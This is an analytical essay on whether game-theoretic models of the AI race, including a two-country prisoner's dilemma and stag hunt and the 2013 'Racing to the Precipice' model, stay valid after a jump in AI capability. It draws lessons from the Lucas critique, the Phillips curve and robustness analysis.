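# Do Game-Theoretic Claims about AI Strategy Survive a Jump in AI Capability?

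## Arguments from payoffs and why they might outlast a technology

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists use it to study markets and auctions, and strategists have applied it to nuclear weapons since the early Cold War. More recently, researchers have applied it to the rivalry between the companies and states that build artificial intelligence. A typical claim is that two rivals will both hurry and neglect safety, although each would prefer that neither did.

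Arguments from payoffs are appealing partly because governments and companies have to choose a strategy for advanced AI before the advanced systems exist. They can study how current systems fail, how fast a competitor can copy them, and which safeguards work, but there could be a discontinuity, meaning a jump in AI capability so large and fast that this evidence may no longer apply. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) dealt with this by assuming a world where artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks) exists or is imminent, and reasoning from the history of rivalry between the United States and China. They made no judgment about whether AGI will emerge.

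An argument about a rivalry can outlast a change in technology only if something in the rivalry stays the same. Game theorists suggest that the incentives might. A structural claim is a claim about behaviour derived from payoffs, moves and information, without detail about how the technology works.

### A race between two countries

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, what each knows when choosing, and a number for how much each player values the outcome of every combination of actions, called a payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own, so players can be stuck in one that all of them dislike.

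Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, present a very simple model of an AI race. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives A, and the other country receives B because it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

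The RAND researchers don't assign numbers to these quantities. For illustration, let A be 10, B be 2, x be one quarter and c be 1. If both countries keep to the baseline pace, each expects 5 + 1 = 6. A country that accelerates alone wins three times in four and expects 7.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 7, while its slower rival expects 2.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 3. If both accelerate, each expects 6 − 1 = 5. The table lists Country 1's payoff first.

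| Shared cost c = 1 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerate** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 does better to accelerate whether Country 2 stays at baseline (7 against 6) or accelerates (5 against 3). The same is true for Country 2, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to accelerate. Each then gets 5, although each would get 6 if both stayed at baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. A promise to stay at baseline doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

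Now raise the shared cost from 1 to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| Shared cost c = 3 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1: accelerate** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Baseline is now the better reply to a baseline rival (6 against 5), but accelerating is still the better reply to an accelerating rival (3 against 1). The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both countries hold to baseline and one where both accelerate, and both countries prefer the first. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit alone. The obstacle to restraint is doubt about the rival. With these numbers, a country should hold to baseline only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

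The race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when c rises above (½ − x)(A − B). This expression is what a country gains by accelerating against a baseline rival, before counting the danger. It multiplies the extra chance of winning by the difference in payoff between first and second place. Here it equals ¼ × 8 = 2. This threshold is a conditional result, meaning it follows if the model's assumptions hold. A, B, x and c are the model's parameters, the quantities it takes as given.

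Much of the public argument about which game describes the AI race is about the values of the parameters rather than the algebra. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind for good, and that any arms control in the early phase of superintelligence would therefore be unstable. In the notation above, he thinks A − B is enormous. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage in full and disputes it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but they conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for the stag hunt. They argue that a technology able to defeat a superpower's armed forces invites attack while it is being built,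 that losing control of it would be a disaster for the state that built it, and that whoever runs it could also overpower their own government. These dangers all go into c.

### Why the argument might carry over

The inequality has terms for coming first, coming second, the benefit of haste and the risk of haste. None of these terms refers to neural networks, training data, chips, or the method engineers use to get a system to follow instructions. Replacing all of present machine learning with a technique nobody has thought of yet would not change any of the premises, so it could not refute the conclusion. To refute it, someone would have to show that the payoffs now come in a different order.

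These equilibria also depend only on the order of the payoffs. If 7, 6, 5 and 3 in the first table become 700, 20, 19 and −4, both countries still accelerate. The stag hunt in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and has the same two equilibria as the second table. While a forecast of how often a future system will make a certain error needs a roughly correct number, a strategist can work out whether two rivals will race with payoffs that are wrong by a factor of a hundred, as long as their ranking is right.

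A case from practice supports the same point. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) complained that analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accident, and so looked only at the last person or machine in the causal chain. They proposed a structural perspective, based on the assumption that in many situations the level of risk would stay much the same even if one agent behaved differently. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting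 the unit.

Better vision would not have saved that pedestrian, and an explanation based on career and market pressure applies just as well to a car with different software. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* likens the idea to what the researcher Andrew Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches the same outcome whichever agents carry it out. Still, this is a single crash, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe picked it because it illustrates their point. It shows that incentives can matter more than engineering, but not how often they do.

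Some limits apply to any system, however capable. James Fearon, a political scientist, gives two in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Arrow's theorem proves that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of weak conditions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves, roughly, that no procedure can guarantee honest answers about preferences in every problem of collective choice. AGI therefore cannot find such a method or procedure. The small race model holds in the same way, because a payoff of 7 is better than a payoff of 6 at any level of intelligence.

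### What the numbers stand for

However, the ranking of the four cells depends on the sizes of A, B, x and c, each of which summarizes facts about technology. The value of x is how much speed a country gains by dropping safety work. The gap A − B depends on how long a lead lasts, and c depends on how hard the system is to control. An analyst who leaves out the architecture is still making assumptions about it in these four numbers, where they are harder to see.

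Abraham and colleagues explicitly define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, with payoffs that differ materially from those of current applications, so nobody can infer A or c from the present market. The inequality still applies after the jump, but a government would need new values of A and c to tell whether it is satisfied.

Facts about technology can change the type of game even when the danger of haste stays the same. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that knowledge about AI leaks too quickly for a lead to be worth much. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Suppose such leaks raise the value of second place from 2 to 8. The gain from accelerating alone then falls from 2 to 0.5, and the prisoner's dilemma in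 the first table becomes a stag hunt, even though the shared cost is still 1.

But the evidence of leakage between 2024 and 2026 comes from before any discontinuity. The two law professors concede that an AI system able to improve itself could give its owner a lasting lead if the returns were exponential. They doubt the returns would be, because returns in technology usually diminish and because hardware and electricity will probably limit how fast AI improves. These reasons are sensible, but they are engineering forecasts, so the case against racing depends on the technology as much as the case for racing does.

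Zwetsloot and Dafoe, whose avalanche analogy is a good argument for transfer, say much the same in the other half of their article. A technology can shape the incentives in the first place. One interpretation of the First World War, which historians still debate, is that railway timetables forced governments that mostly meant to defend themselves to make all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether AI blurs attack and defence, creates new trade-offs between safety and performance, and makes competition look more winner-take-all. They add that social scientists will need technical experts to answer such questions.

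A jump could also change the form of the game, meaning who the players are, what they can do, in what order, and what they know. Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes, observes that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and that deterrence depends on this. He argues that, in the view of those who fear AGI, building it and firing it are the same act, so the loser has no chance to retaliate. If he is right, a move that existed in the nuclear game is missing from this one. Arbel and Tokson's complaint that AI has no finish line is also about form, since the model above ends when somebody reaches AGI.

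In a second, repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries collect returns from ordinary AI in every round until AGI arrives. With the same prisoner's dilemma numbers, and with each country's pace fixed for the duration, mutual baseline becomes an equilibrium if a country earns enough more per round by staying at baseline with its rival than by accelerating alone. The difference has to exceed about 0.11 if the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round, and 1 if the chance is 50 percent, so patience helps less when the jump is nearer and more sudden. The careful country might well earn less before AGI arrives, in which case mutual baseline is not an equilibrium. If the countries can instead react to each other's past conduct, the threat to accelerate permanently after one breach can keep both at baseline, provided that AGI is unlikely in any single round and that, until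 it arrives, the countries earn more when both stay at baseline than when both accelerate.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper on the United States and China, Root (2026) found that repetition made the rivalry worse. His one-shot game is also a prisoner's dilemma, but its equilibrium is mutual sabotage, and later versions add sudden "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes. He finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once he adds accumulating existential and systemic risks. The two papers presumably reach opposite conclusions about repetition because their models allow different moves, and the moves available after a jump in capability again depend on the technology.

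Fearon has a more basic worry about arguments in this style, which he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Someone proposes that AGI could seize control of a rival's nuclear command system. If a critic objects that the rival can disconnect the system from all networks, the proposer replies that AGI will brainwash the officers who run it. If the proposal is perfect missile defence and the critic objects that the rival could smuggle small bombs into the country, the reply is that AGI will detect the smuggling. An author who can answer every objection with a new capability can choose any payoffs and derive any strategy from them.

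Fearon's remedy is to ask what no AI could do, however it was built. No AI could break the laws of physics, or predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order goes out. A disarming nuclear strike would remain a gamble, because nobody can rehearse it and an enormous number of things must go right. Fearon admits that these bounds are loose. But they give those who think game-theoretic claims survive a jump in capability an argument that goes beyond pure mathematics, because a bound on a parameter can still hold after the jump has made every estimate of its value obsolete.

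### Three questions for any such argument

Economists met a version of this problem in the 1970s with the Lucas critique, the warning that relations estimated under one policy may break down under another. Whether the argument comes from economics or from AI strategy, as with the 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, three questions help to sort what lasts in it from what doesn't:

1. What is the conditional result, stated with all its assumptions?
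2. Which parameters would the jump change, and in which direction?
3. Would the form of the game change?

In the race between two countries, the choice between racing and restraint depends on whether (½ − x)(A − B) is larger than c. A jump in capability could change every term. Self-improving systems might widen the gap between first and second place, which favours racing, but they might also be harder to control, which raises c and favours restraint. The model does not determine which effect is larger. Abraham and colleagues also build the game on the assumptions that exactly one country succeeds, that both see the same risks and rewards, and that governments decide the pace while companies follow. The last assumption is already a simplification, and a company whose systems had suddenly become far more capable than anyone else's might become a player in its own right.

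## What economics learned from the Phillips curve

Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1930s. They estimate relations from past data, such as how much spending rises with income, and governments use these relations to judge untried policies. Sometimes a relation that held for decades fails as soon as a government acts on it. The economists who studied such failures were thinking about inflation and taxes, so the comparison with AI strategy is this report's own.

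### Autonomy

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) used a car to explain autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. Suppose someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and records the top speed for each position of the gas pedal. The record can be very accurate, and it is all a driver needs to hold a chosen speed. But it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may become useless if any working part changes. The same pedal position would also give a different speed uphill. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have far more autonomy, because they describe how one part of the car works regardless of what happens in the others.

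Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A relation is more autonomous when it holds in a larger share of the structures the economy might plausibly have. That share depends on which structures the economist thought to include, and Haavelmo admitted that logic alone can't supply them. He called constructing autonomous relations an art that relies on intuition and factual knowledge.

He also used the term "confluent" for a relation that an economist gets by combining several others. A confluent relation usually has less autonomy than each of its components, and never more.

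An example of a pedal record in AI strategy would be a finding that laboratories cut a month of testing whenever a rival announces a stronger model. This pattern would depend on current release schedules, investors and testing methods, and a jump in capability could end it. The claim that a country takes whichever option gives it the higher payoff would probably hold in many more circumstances. However, the forecast that two countries will both accelerate combines this claim with others about the value of a lead and the danger of haste. The forecast is therefore a confluent relation, and it can't be more autonomous than the least autonomous of those claims.

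### A menu of inflation and unemployment

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of British data from 1861 to 1957, in which wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for prices in the United States and described it as a menu of choices between unemployment and inflation. They roughly estimated that stable prices would require unemployment of 5 to 6 percent, while unemployment of 3 percent would come with inflation of 4 to 5 percent a year. They warned that the curve might change shape in the longer run.

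Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps explained in the late 1960s why the tradeoff between inflation and unemployment would not last. Workers care about what their wages will buy. If prices rise faster than workers expected, labour becomes cheaper for a while and firms hire more people. Once workers expect the higher inflation, they bargain for higher wages, and unemployment returns to its old level with inflation still high. In 1975 unemployment in the United States averaged about 8.5 percent and prices rose by about 9 percent, a combination that the Phillips curve drawn for the United States in 1960 did not include.

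The economist James Forder thinks the usual version of this story is largely a myth. *Friedman's Nobel Lecture and the Phillips Curve Myth* (2010) argues that orthodox economists often rejected Phillips's analysis, that almost none mistook the curve for a lasting trade-off, and that very few advocated inflation. In *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, Forder adds that readers in the 1960s did not take Samuelson and Solow's 1960 paper as a case for inflation. He may well be right about what economists believed, but the trade-off was certainly in their forecasting models. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), traced it to the 1955 version of one such model and found it in all the large models of his day. When economists used these models to test Friedman and Phelps's claim that permanently higher inflation would not lower average unemployment, all the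 simulations contradicted it.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas thought the simulations could not show what a new policy would do. The equations in a large economic model describe how much households and firms consume, invest and produce. The best rule for making these choices depends on how a household or firm expects prices and taxes to move. A new policy changes how prices or taxes move. Households and firms that notice will adopt a different rule, and the old equations will no longer describe their behavior. An economist who simulates the new policy with the old equations is therefore assuming that nobody will change their rule in response.

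One of Lucas's examples is a small model of the Phillips curve, with output in place of unemployment. Each seller sees the price of her own good but not prices elsewhere. If only her price has risen, she gains by producing more. If all prices have risen together, she doesn't. She can't tell which has happened, so she attributes a fraction θ of any unexpected rise to her own market:

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

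Here τ² measures how much prices vary between markets, and σ² measures how far the general price level strays from what people expected. Let β be the strength of a seller's response to a rise that she believes is hers alone. If inflation varies randomly around an average of π, and sellers know this, total output compared with its trend is

output = θβ × (inflation − π)

Let β be 2, τ² be 3, σ² be 1 and π be 2 percent. Then θ is ¾, and output equals 1.5 × inflation − 3. An economist with decades of data from this economy would find that output was 3 percent above trend in years with 4 percent inflation. Suppose the government then permanently raises average inflation to 4 percent, expecting output to stay 3 percent above trend.

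| Policy | Average inflation (π) | Unpredictability (σ²) | Relation in the data | Output at 4% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 1 | 1.5 × inflation − 3 | 3% above trend |
| Higher inflation | 4% | 1 | 1.5 × inflation − 6 | on trend |
| Higher and more erratic | 4% | 9 | 0.5 × inflation − 2 | on trend |

The extra output disappears because sellers now expect 4 percent inflation and no longer mistake it for a rise in their own price. If the new policy also makes inflation harder to predict, the slope falls by two-thirds, since sellers learn that most surprises in their own price come from general inflation. The slope and intercept of the original relation both depended on the old policy, the slope through σ² and the intercept through π. The economist could not see this in the data because the policy never changed over the period the data covered.

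A good forecasting record is therefore no evidence that a model can predict what would happen under a different policy. Lucas held this view even though he accepted that the large models forecast the next few quarters well. He expected them to improve, partly because forecasters kept re-estimating the equations as they drifted.

The errors can be large. In another example, Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that invest. A firm has more reason to invest now if it expects the credit to vanish next year than if it expects the credit to last. Economists had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms regarded every tax change as permanent. Using realistic figures for interest and depreciation, Lucas calculated that a credit that came often but never lasted would have about seven times the effect estimated on that assumption. A credit that was typically absent for five years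 and present for one would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect.

A laboratory's willingness to delay a release could shift in the same way. A laboratory that expects many more releases loses little by postponing one. If its managers came to believe that the next system would decide who wins the race, they would follow a different rule, and earlier delays would be a poor guide to whether they would delay again.

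### Deep parameters

Lucas's argument suggests building models from quantities that policy doesn't alter, such as β in the small model. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable because it reflects how well goods keep in storage and how willing people are to work more today and less tomorrow. Economists call such parameters "deep". They describe tastes and technology, and a model derives behaviour from them, including people's expectations about policy. Many central banks now use models of this kind. Schorfheide points out in *Comment* that policy analysis with these models assumes that the preference and technology parameters do not change with the policy under study.

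For a central bank the assumption is reasonable, since raising interest rates doesn't change how long grain keeps in a silo. Payoff-based arguments about AI take the same approach, but an AI transition changes technology, which is one of the two anchors. The payoffs in the race model depend on technology, and even β could change with it. If machines did most of the work, supply would no longer depend much on whether people prefer to work today or tomorrow, so β would need a new estimate even though nobody's tastes had changed.

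Lucas wrote in a footnote that technological change also shifts the parameters of production, and that a random walk, a series of small independent steps, probably describes these shifts well. A forecaster can cope with a random walk by re-estimating the model every year, but a discontinuity is by definition too large and too fast for that.

Tastes may be a better basis for prediction than technology. A government that wants to survive and fears domination by a rival will probably have the same wants and fears after a jump in AI capability. But whether racing serves those aims depends on the technology.

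### How stable the deep parameters were

Economists have tested whether the Lucas critique matters in practice, and the results count against both Lucas and the modellers who followed his advice. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence that substantiated the critique. They also tested whether a relation for money demand in Britain stayed constant when the process behind its inputs changed, and the evidence went against Lucas. They did not examine whether deep parameters are stable.

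Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested whether the parameters of three small models of the American economy stayed the same when the Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates. They used data from 1966 to 1997, a period that includes the change made in October 1979 under the new chairman, Paul Volcker, and later changes. Two of the models were forward-looking, the kind Lucas recommended, with consumers and firms who plan ahead. The third was backward-looking and predicted inflation and output from their own recent values and from interest rates.

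The backward-looking model passed the tests. If its parameters had been constant, differences as large as those in the data would have arisen by chance between 19 and 66 percent of the time, depending on how the period was divided. For the simpler forward-looking model, the chance was less than one in ten million. The other forward-looking model, which allowed for persistent random shocks, did better but still failed every test at the usual 5 percent level.

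Poor fit partly explains this result. The simpler forward-looking model fitted the data so badly that the test had little power to detect a change in its slopes, and only its intercepts could be shown to have moved. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a break instead of choosing it from history, the backward-looking model also showed some instability. Once they included the Federal Reserve's behaviour, none of the three models was stable over the whole period. They concluded that a basis in theory doesn't guarantee stability and that every model needs testing, not that economists should stop building models from deep parameters.

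Lubik and Surico (2006) defended Lucas in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*. They generated artificial data from a model economy in which people look ahead, and changed its monetary policy about as much as the Federal Reserve's had changed around 1980. Backward-looking equations must shift when policy changes in such an economy. The standard tests usually missed the shift, because they assume that random errors are equally large before and after it, and the new policy had made the errors smaller. When Lubik and Surico corrected for this, the tests detected instability in both the artificial and the American data.

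Their correction casts doubt on the favorable results of earlier tests of backward-looking models, but it doesn't show that the deep parameters are stable. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) allowed the parameters of a forward-looking model to drift and found strong evidence that they did. Models of this type often give each firm a fixed chance of changing its price in any quarter, which treats a choice firms make as a constant. In the American data, the pricing parameters moved with inflation, presumably because firms revise their prices more often when inflation is high.

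Game-theoretic arguments about AI probably also treat as fixed some quantities that depend on the players' choices. The cost of safety work may be one, because a laboratory can spend money to reduce it. Economists could at least test their models against several past changes of policy. But Estrella and Fuhrer warn that a model that was stable through past changes may not be stable through future ones, and they studied changes in how one central bank set interest rates.

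### Agreement among models

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed a different remedy, which was to study the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. He argued that a model of a complicated system can't be general, realistic and precise at once, so modellers have to simplify, and then they can't tell whether a result comes from the system or from the simplification. If the models all lead to the same result, the result is robust, and it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." For example, he used three quite different models to derive the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions.

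Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that agreement among models proves less than it seems to. If one of the models is known to be true, a result that follows from all of them is true. But nobody knows that any of Levins's models is true. If all of them are false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence about the world. They may agree because they share a false assumption, in which case the models are not independent.

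In 2006 the philosopher Michael Weisberg tried to explain what robustness analysis can still achieve. In his account, the modeller finds the structure that the agreeing models share, then concludes that, other things being equal, any system with this structure will show the same behaviour. His main example concerns predators and prey. A poison that kills both in proportion to their numbers raises the share of prey, because the surviving prey face fewer predators while the surviving predators have less food. This result also holds in models that limit how many prey the environment can feed. Someone still has to observe a given lake or field to find out whether it has the shared structure.

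This gives a fair test of some claims about AI races. The two RAND papers disagree about repeated play, so a general claim that repetition helps is not robust. They agree that the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, but both assume the players are two states, so their agreement would count for much less if a jump in capability brought in other players.

Levins's method works best when the models differ in exactly the assumption that is in doubt. All present models of AI rivalry predate any discontinuity, and they are likely to share the assumptions that seem natural in this period. Adding another model helps only if it drops one of those assumptions.

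### What a model can teach

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein would reject much of this discussion, because he doesn't think game theory predicts behaviour. He has compared economic models to fables. A fable leaves out most of life to make one situation clear, and reading it may help people think better, but nobody tests it against data or uses it to decide what to do. On this view, the model of a race between two countries survives a jump in capability because it was never a forecast.

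Rubinstein also argued in 1991 that a game should represent how the players see their situation rather than the physical facts. If so, a jump in AI capability changes the game only if someone notices it, and a false rumour of a jump can also change the game.

Auction theorists have a good answer to his general scepticism. In 2000 game theorists helped the British government design an auction of mobile-phone licences that raised about £22.5 billion. But the government wrote and enforced the rules of that auction, so the theorists knew what game the bidders were playing. In a race to build AI, nobody has the power to set and enforce the rules, and the moves open to the players may change during the race.

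The economist Robert Sugden took a position between these two in a 2000 paper on what he called credible worlds. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coins on a grid to represent two groups of residents. Residents move if fewer than about a third of their neighbours belong to their own group. They would all accept being in a minority, yet the grid usually ends up sharply divided. No one can deduce from this how Chicago became segregated, but Sugden thinks people learn from the grid by induction, much as they would draw conclusions about one city from studies of several others. They are willing to do so if the model's world seems like it could exist, as the characters in a realistic novel do.

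Sugden's account explains why a table with four cells can persuade people about AI. Readers recognise the pattern because they have seen governments compete for weapons and companies hurry products to market. But they judge what is possible by the world before the jump in AI capability. The race model may therefore seem more credible than it should, because its countries behave like those of the past, and a correct model of the world after the jump might seem far-fetched to them.

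## The 2013 model "Racing to the Precipice"

In the race between two countries, each side picks one of two speeds, and the danger of haste is a single number. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets competitors choose how careful to be on a continuous scale and calculates how likely the race is to end in disaster. Several later models extend this one. The paper is best known for the surprising result that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about each other.

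### The teams and their choices

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. (In the earlier model, c was the shared cost.) Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would rather have a disaster than see a rival win.

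Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much the teams can differ in capability relative to that reduction. If μ is 10, most races between two teams have a leader who could take every precaution and still win. If μ is 0.1, any team can overtake any other by being slightly less careful.

### When no team knows its capability

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

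Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same safety level s in equilibrium, and no team gains by changing its level while the others keep theirs. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its score rises by ε, so it now beats a rival who would have won by less than ε. The chance of such a narrow finish is ε/μ. More teams mean more rivals to overtake, but also fewer races in which this team is near the front, and the two effects cancel.
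2. In those races the team now gets s, where it would have got (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × es/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In those races its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so es/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en).

When this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which reaches zero when μ equals en.

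With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the risk is 0.75. If μ is 3 instead, the formula gives 1.5, which is above the maximum safety level of 1, so both teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. They are still rivals and want to win, but capability now decides so many races that skipping precautions would rarely change the result.

### When teams know more

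Next, suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not those of its rivals. All teams follow the same rule for choosing safety. Let s′ be the rate at which safety rises with capability under this rule. A rival with one more unit of capability then has only 1 − s′ more units of score, so a cut of ε in safety is enough to overtake rivals with up to ε/(1 − s′) more capability. Balancing the gain against the added risk, as before, gives

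es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′)

The solution is s = x/T, where T = e(n − 1) + 1, with s capped at 1. Capable teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take risks because they would rarely win otherwise. Most of the danger therefore comes from races in which every team happens to be weak.

The best of n random draws between 0 and μ averages nμ/(n + 1). Dividing this by T gives the winner's average safety, as long as μ is below T, so

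risk = 1 − nμ / ((n + 1)T)

When μ is larger than T, the most capable teams are completely safe, and the risk is Tⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ).

In the last case, every team knows every capability, and only the top two teams matter. Let s be the leader's safety level and Δ its margin in capability over the second team. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by undercutting it, and the leader would lose the race. For example, with e = 0.5 and a margin of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.6. The second team could win only with a safety level of 0.3 or less, which is worth no more to it than the 0.3 it gets when the leader wins.

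The margin between the best and second-best of n draws averages μ/(n + 1), so the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. For larger μ the formula needs an extra term, because safety can't rise above 1 when the margin is larger than e:

risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ)

Here the danger comes from close races, even between two very capable teams. The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams.

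| Enmity e | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

### Which results depend on the parameters

In the model, neither a higher μ nor a lower e ever raises the risk, however many teams there are and whatever they know. A higher μ spreads the teams' capabilities further apart, which leaves less to gain from cutting corners, and a lower e makes losing matter less. Anyone who accepts the assumptions can rely on both results without estimating any parameters.

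But a government can't judge how dangerous a race is from the direction of an effect. In the last three rows of the table, all teams rank the outcomes the same way, with their own success first, a rival's success second and disaster last. Yet with public information, the risk falls from 0.67 to 0.16 as μ rises. Unlike in the race between two countries, the ranking of the payoffs isn't enough to find the equilibria here, because the teams choose how much risk to take, and that choice depends on the sizes of the payoffs and of μ.

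The effect of adding teams depends on what the teams know. Adding teams raises the risk when they have public information, and also when they have no information, unless μ is so large that the risk stays at zero. With e = 1 and μ = 3, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.54 with public information and from 0 to 0.40 with no information. With private information, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.56 to 0.72. If μ is 6 instead, the same change lowers it from 0.021 to 0.005, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. With e still at 0.5, the effect changes direction when μ is about 3.8.

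The surprising result about information is also conditional. Teams that know nothing are always at least as safe as teams that know something, but public information can be safer than private information. With two teams and e = 0.5, public information is safer when μ is below about 1.67 and more dangerous above that. In the abstract, Armstrong and colleagues make the general claim that danger grows as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, but in the body they say that public information can be safer when μ and e are low.

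The better policy switches because openness is dangerous when a rival is close behind, while secrecy is dangerous when all n teams are weak. As μ grows, the chance that one particular rival is close behind shrinks in proportion to 1/μ, and the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/μⁿ. Secrecy is therefore better when capability matters a lot, and openness may be better when capability matters little and the teams are not bitter rivals.

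### How automated research could change μ, e and n

Armstrong and colleagues describe μ as "largely determined by the technology" and doubt that anyone can do much about it, except by steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains little. A jump in capability would probably change μ, but we can't predict the direction from the model.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Because μ is a ratio, faster research alone need not change it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models AI systems that speed up AI research. At full speed, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. A month spent on safety tests therefore gives up about five times as much capability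 progress in the second half as in the first. But a month's lead is also about five times as large in capability, so μ can stay the same. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the same would hold for any acceleration that increases leads and delays by the same factor.

μ depends on how long leads are compared with how long safety work takes. If a leading laboratory's systems mostly speed up its own research, leads will grow and μ will rise, which makes the race safer. If every laboratory can rent equally good AI researchers, leads will shrink and μ will fall. Automation also affects how long safety work takes, since AI systems could do much of that work but could also become harder to check.

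If automation halves the score a team must give up for complete safety, the effect in the 2013 model is the same as doubling μ. With no information, two teams, e = 1 and μ = 0.5, the risk falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Each team still gives up μ/(en) of score, using the original μ, but gets twice as much safety for it.

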